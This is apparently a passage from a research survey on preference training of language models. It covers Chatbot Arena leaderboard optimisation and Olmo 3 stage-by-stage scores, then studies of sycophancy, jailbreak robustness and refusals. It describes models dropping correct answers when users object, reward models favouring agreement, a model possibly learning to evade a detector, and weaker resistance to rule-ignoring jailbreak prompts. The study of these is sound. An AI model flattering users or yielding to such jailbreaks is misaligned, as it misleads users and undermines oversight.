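People who saw only the text added 0.4 points over unaided AI labelling. This is not a clear improvement, because the team had found a 0.6-point difference between similar batches of data before the test. The large gain came when annotators could look up facts and have code executed. The best "human" labels therefore came from people and language models together, and checking the answers seems to have mattered more than having a person choose between them.

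The pipeline also reversed the labels on pairs it had rejected. Adding these relabelled pairs to the training data raised the largest reward model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Gao, Li and colleagues had gained almost nothing from reversing doubtful UltraFeedback labels. However, they were training chat models on one dataset, while the Skywork pool combined dozens of sources of uneven quality.

All these gains are in reward-model accuracy, and may not carry over to a chat model.

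### Training for public votes

Chatbot Arena gives developers a strong reason to optimise directly for human preference, because human votes decide its widely followed ranking. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and its announcement included an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". The software developer Simon Willison reproduces the announcement in *llama 4*.

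That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard answers. LMArena, which runs the site, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules.

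The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April (The Decoder, 2025), though neighbouring models often differed only marginally in score. The gap between its rank and the experimental version's shows that a customised version can do much better with voters. Users noticed a difference in style, but Meta may have changed other things too, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* found it unclear how much effect the customisation had. The ranks also don't show whether the experimental version was worse at other tasks, so they are weaker evidence of over-optimisation than a score that falls during training.

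A developer can also raise its Arena score without changing how it trains. The site let some companies test many versions and publish only the best score, which amounts to best-of-n sampling with models instead of completions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private Meta models on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4.

Part of any such gain is luck. The study was led by researchers at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The team submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With errors that large, the top-ranked of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high on average.

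The team also tested what a developer could gain from training on Arena data. It used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not preference training, on a 7-billion-parameter base model, with three mixtures of the same size that contained different shares of Arena conversations. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the Arena. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

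| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while MMLU fell slightly, which the team sees as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. Some of the advantage probably comes from familiar questions, since 7.3% of the prompts received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But MMLU did not fall steadily as the share of Arena data grew, and a multiple-choice test would miss most improvements in conversation. The experiment gives good evidence that Arena data helps on Arena-style prompts, but much weaker evidence that it harms a model elsewhere.

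## What preference training changes in a model's behaviour

The Allen Institute released versions of its Olmo 3 Instruct models from each stage of training (SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning), so anyone can test the same model before and after preference training. Some behaviours changed because the developers chose pairs to change them, such as solving mathematics problems, while others changed without anyone aiming at them, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objects.

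### Olmo 3 scores at each stage

The table gives scores that Ettinger and colleagues measured for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct and the 7-billion-parameter model. LiveCodeBench tests programming. IFBench is a second test of how well a model follows precise instructions, and the developers did not use it during development.

| Benchmark | Scored by | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B final | 7B SFT | 7B DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
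| MATH | Correct answer | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 65.1 | 79.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Running the code | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| MMLU | Correct answer | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | Program | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| IFBench | Program | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 29.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | AI judge | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 43.3 |
| Safety | Average of several tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.9 |

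The gain of 12.2 points on MATH is good evidence that DPO made the larger model more capable, because better style alone can't make a wrong final answer right. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by more than twice as much, but it depends on an AI judge. It is a length-controlled win rate, as in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of models, so longer answers alone shouldn't explain the rise. The judge could still favour a style that the model picked up from GPT-4.1, which labelled nearly half of the pairs.

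IFEval scores barely changed at either model size. The larger model already scored 87.7, so it had little room to improve, but its IFBench score rose by 6.6 points. The safety score fell by 3.2 points in the larger model and rose slightly in the smaller one, so this kind of training does not always lower safety scores.

Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately gave up some of the possible gains to get shorter answers. When they limited how much longer the chosen completion could be than the rejected one, scores on MATH and AIME fell, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the one with shorter answers. Reinforcement learning that started from that model later went more smoothly and ended with better results.

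In the reasoning version, DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. This suggests that training did more than make the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### When a user objects to a correct answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied one form, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects.

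The study tested 49 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all of them answered correctly. After the model's answer, the user sent one of 11 objections, which ranged from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. The model then had to reply with a single letter. The rate of giving way is the share of these second answers that were wrong, averaged over the 11 objections. Since the first answer was always right, every change was a mistake, and the test can't show whether a model also changes its mind when it should.

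Olmo 3 7B gave in 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the full MMLU rose slightly during DPO, from 56.3% to 57.5%, so a loss of knowledge does not explain the increase.

To find the cause, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model again on different parts of the preference data.

| Further training | Rate of giving way |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.5% |
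| DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO on the judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on the two-model pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the two-model pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on all the chosen completions | 21.3% |

The two-model pairs, in which Qwen3 32B's completion is chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's, had the largest effect. Imitating the chosen completions produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so much of the effect came from the contrast within the pairs. Six other preference losses, including SimPO, gave rates between 32% and 45%, so changing the loss did not help.

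Reversing the labels isn't a practical remedy. The resulting model's MMLU accuracy fell to 39.3%, partly because it often wrote long answers that the test cut off before the model chose an option. It gave way only 0.6% of the time when the user just objected, but 81.7% of the time when the user named a specific wrong answer.

The type of objection changes the main result too. With six objections that named a wrong answer, Olmo 3 7B gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. The SFT checkpoint already gave way so often that DPO could hardly make it worse. Blank and colleagues point out that the ranking of models was mostly the same with both kinds of objection, but the difference between these two checkpoints disappeared.

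Qwen3 0.6B showed a similar pattern. It changed its answer after 0.6% of the vague objections and 59.1% of those that named an answer. A weak model may repeat the letter it first chose because it has not connected the objection with its answer. Some of the increase after DPO could therefore come from the model responding more to the user's latest message, which is useful in most other conversations.

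### The generators' own rates

Qwen3 32B gave in to the vague objections 13.6% of the time, more than 20 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues suspected that the trained model had learned this difference, so they generated new completions for the same prompts with nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, always pairing two models from the same family, and trained 15 more models.

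For each dataset they calculated

log(chosen generator's rate / rejected generator's rate)

This measure, which is similar to the ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO, explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave way. These are some of the datasets:

| Chosen over rejected | Generators' own rates | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
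| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6% and 5.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 26.3% and 24.2% | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |

In the OLMo 2 pairs, the smaller generator gave way more often than the larger one. Training a model to prefer the smaller generator's responses made it give way more often, while training it to prefer the larger generator's responses left the rate roughly unchanged. Model size alone therefore can't explain the effect.

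Other rows fit less well. Qwen3 14B gave way slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring its completions doubled the trained model's rate. The two Llama models had nearly equal rates, but the trained model's rate still rose to 21.9%. The difference in quality between two generators, or something associated with it, probably also contributes. The datasets with Qwen3 0.6B also strongly influence the correlation, because a rate close to zero makes the ratio extreme.

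Tülu 3 8B's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO on its original preference data. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the completions with those of Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate after DPO was 27.0%, so the prompts had not kept the rate low.

The likely explanation is that Tülu 3's judge chose among completions by many models, so no single model's habits matched the labels. Blank and colleagues could not check this because the dataset does not record which model wrote each completion. Using a judge does not always prevent an increase, since Olmo 3's judged pairs raised the rate to 21.1%. More capable models were often more sycophantic in this test, and a judge that picks the best answers will often pick answers from those models.

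The study covers only two families of trained models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one kind of conversation. The results might differ for larger models or for models that can explain their answer instead of replying with a letter.

### Looking for the responsible pairs

Almost nothing in the Olmo 3 preference data resembles the test. Only 4% of the pairs contain a conversation with several turns. Out of about 260,000 pairs, Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrected the model on a fact. In those, both completions made the correction, and the chosen one was simply better written or more complete.

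Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, also scored how far each completion agreed with the user's stated or implied beliefs. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen completions and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one completion in a pair endorsed a false belief, that completion was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for true beliefs. The labels therefore appeared to favour correcting the user.

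Next they used the model's internal vectors to look for the pairs responsible. They recorded how these vectors changed between SFT and DPO when the model answered the test questions. They then calculated a similar difference between the chosen and rejected completions of each training pair, and removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to that change. Removing up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce the rate.

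The same method had worked on a different behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes how OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with certain harmful requests that it had refused before. Blank and colleagues report that removing 30,000 flagged pairs and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%.

A second selection method did no better at finding the sycophantic pairs. It scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure favoured the chosen completion over the rejected one. With Olmo 3's training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring two-model pairs made a model no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. The same method did find pairs that changed the model's behaviour in an older preference dataset, which was not built from just two models' outputs.

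Experiments with smaller datasets help explain these failures. Training on 10,000 random two-model pairs raised the rate only to 14.3%, but 50,000 raised it to 27.3% and 75,000 to 31.1%, which matches the full preference data. The effect seems to build up from small differences across a very large number of pairs. Removing 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs still leaves far more than the model needs to learn the behaviour.

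SFT data can be just as hard to filter. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to stop Olmo 3 from writing phrases such as "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling", but removing the 10% of examples flagged by various attribution methods did not make the phrase less common. For diffuse habits like these, changing the models that generate the data looks more promising than deleting examples.

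### Labels that reward agreement

Preference training can also make a model sycophantic more directly, if the people or models labelling the pairs prefer answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

Suppose a user writes that twelve minutes gives an egg a soft yolk, and asks how to cool it. Some completions go along with the mistake and others correct it. Let p be the probability that the model goes along with it before preference training, and let G be the average reward of the agreeing completions minus the average reward of the correcting ones. If training moves the model only slightly, then

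change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × G / β

where β is the cost of moving away from the reference model. With p = 30%, G = 0.1 and β = 1, the probability of agreeing rises by about 2 percentage points. With p = 1%, it rises by only 0.1 points, so a model that almost always corrects the mistake is fairly safe from a small bias in the rewards. Under stronger optimisation the averages are a less reliable guide, because a few completions with very high rewards can decide the result.

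The gap G comes from pairs in which one completion agrees and the other corrects. If the reward model fits the labels perfectly, G is positive when the log-odds of labellers favouring agreement, averaged over these pairs, are positive. This can fail even when most labels favour agreement. Suppose 60% of labellers favour the agreeing completion in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. The log-odds are about 0.4 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth. Their average is slightly negative, so the reward model would score corrections higher on average.

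Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement higher than correction by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 completions that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The endorsing completions had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts.

In best-of-n sampling with an SFT model, drawing more candidates made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less likely on the others. This is expected, because the same rewards selected the answers. The share of prompts where agreement had the higher reward, 30% to 40%, is more informative, because it means that optimisation can increase agreement on some questions while reducing it on most.

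Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a completion endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would keep agreement from rising above its starting level, but do not train a model with it. Applying the penalty would require a reliable detector of agreement, and a model might learn to evade the detector during training.

They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Chatbot Arena collects votes this way, but nobody has yet tested the idea by comparing labels from prompt writers with labels from other people.

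This explanation doesn't fit the Olmo 3 pairs, whose labels usually favoured correcting a false belief, so penalising agreement in those completions would have had very little effect. Both mechanisms may be real, with biased labels mattering more in some datasets and differences between generators in others. A developer who checks only the labels could miss the effect of generator differences.

### Sycophancy before preference training

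Most sycophancy does not begin in preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on every released checkpoint of three models with public training data, Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The first test challenges correct answers to mathematical and medical questions. The second measures how often the model sides with an opinion the user has stated. The third counts how often the model's advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

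The table shows the rate of sycophancy after SFT and then after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged answers | 53.4%, then 48.0% | 60.5%, then 63.8% | 50.9%, then 45.1% |
| Stated opinions | 91.8%, then 91.8% | 79.6%, then 81.8% | 84.8%, then 92.0% |
| Advice | 76.6%, then 74.2% | 83.9%, then 87.9% | 74.5%, then 73.7% |

Preference training raised the rate in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In Olmo 3, the largest increase on stated opinions came later, when reinforcement learning raised the rate from 81.8% to 93.5%.

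These results conflict less with those of Blank and colleagues than the title suggests. Both studies found that, after DPO, Olmo 3 gave way more often when its answers were challenged and Tülu 3 gave way less often. They differ mainly in the size of the increase for Olmo 3, which was 3 points in Yang and colleagues' study and 19 in Blank and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues used more forceful challenges, including detailed arguments and citations, and the SFT model already gave way to most of them. The vague objections used by Blank and colleagues left far more room for the rate to rise.

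Yang and colleagues also looked for an internal direction associated with agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Average activation was similar for SFT and preference data in most cases, but SFT involved 7 to 43 times as many examples. Much of the SFT data came from models that had already been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that appears at the SFT stage may have come from another model's preference data.

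### Refusals, jailbreaks and truthfulness

Safety has been harder to improve with preference pairs than mathematics has. About 10% of the prompts in Olmo 3's preference data came from safety datasets, yet the 32B model's safety score fell. A pair of responses from two models does little to teach when to refuse if both models refuse a harmful request or both comply.

Geng and colleagues found that training Tülu 3 on preference pairs drawn from two models made it easier to jailbreak but barely changed its refusals of plainly harmful requests. On tests of those refusals, the SFT model scored 96.2, and the versions trained with DPO on four preference datasets scored between 95.6 and 96.5. Safety declined mostly on requests that disguised their purpose or told the model to ignore its rules.

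The choice of generators also affected jailbreak resistance. Training a model to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's lowered its resistance by 15.4 points, but training on the same prompts to prefer the 1.5B model's responses to the 0.5B model's lowered it by only 0.9 points. The 1.5B model was harder to jailbreak than the 0.5B model, which is consistent with the idea that differences between generators carry over to the trained model, although the Llama pairs remain an exception.

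Later work found similar losses in larger models. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* tested base models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters and reports that DPO on the Olmo 3 or Tülu 3 data improved general performance but made the models less robust to certain harmful requests. However, DPO reduced at least one weakness in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026), where examples of answering harmless requests made the SFT version of Olmo 3.1 32B more willing to answer harmful ones, but this effect was no longer detectable after DPO.

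Preference training has mostly raised truthfulness scores. The Tülu 3 SFT model scored 46.8 on TruthfulQA, which rose to 57.7 after training on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B and to 56.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the score to 52.1, although the 1.5B model itself scored 46.5. The gains were much smaller for OLMo 2 1B. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports increases of 1.6 to 2.3 points with four public preference datasets and a drop of 0.4 points with a fifth, made up of programming pairs.

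A model can score higher on TruthfulQA and still abandon a true answer when a user objects, because the benchmark doesn't test how models respond to objections.

Preference training can also fail to produce the behaviour its pairs were designed for, even when the margin widens. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the use of DPO to train a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one run, the margin and accuracy on the training pairs were close to perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

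Training can widen the margin considerably with little effect on behaviour when refusals are very rare to begin with. If training raises the probability of a refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model still complies 999 times out of 1,000.
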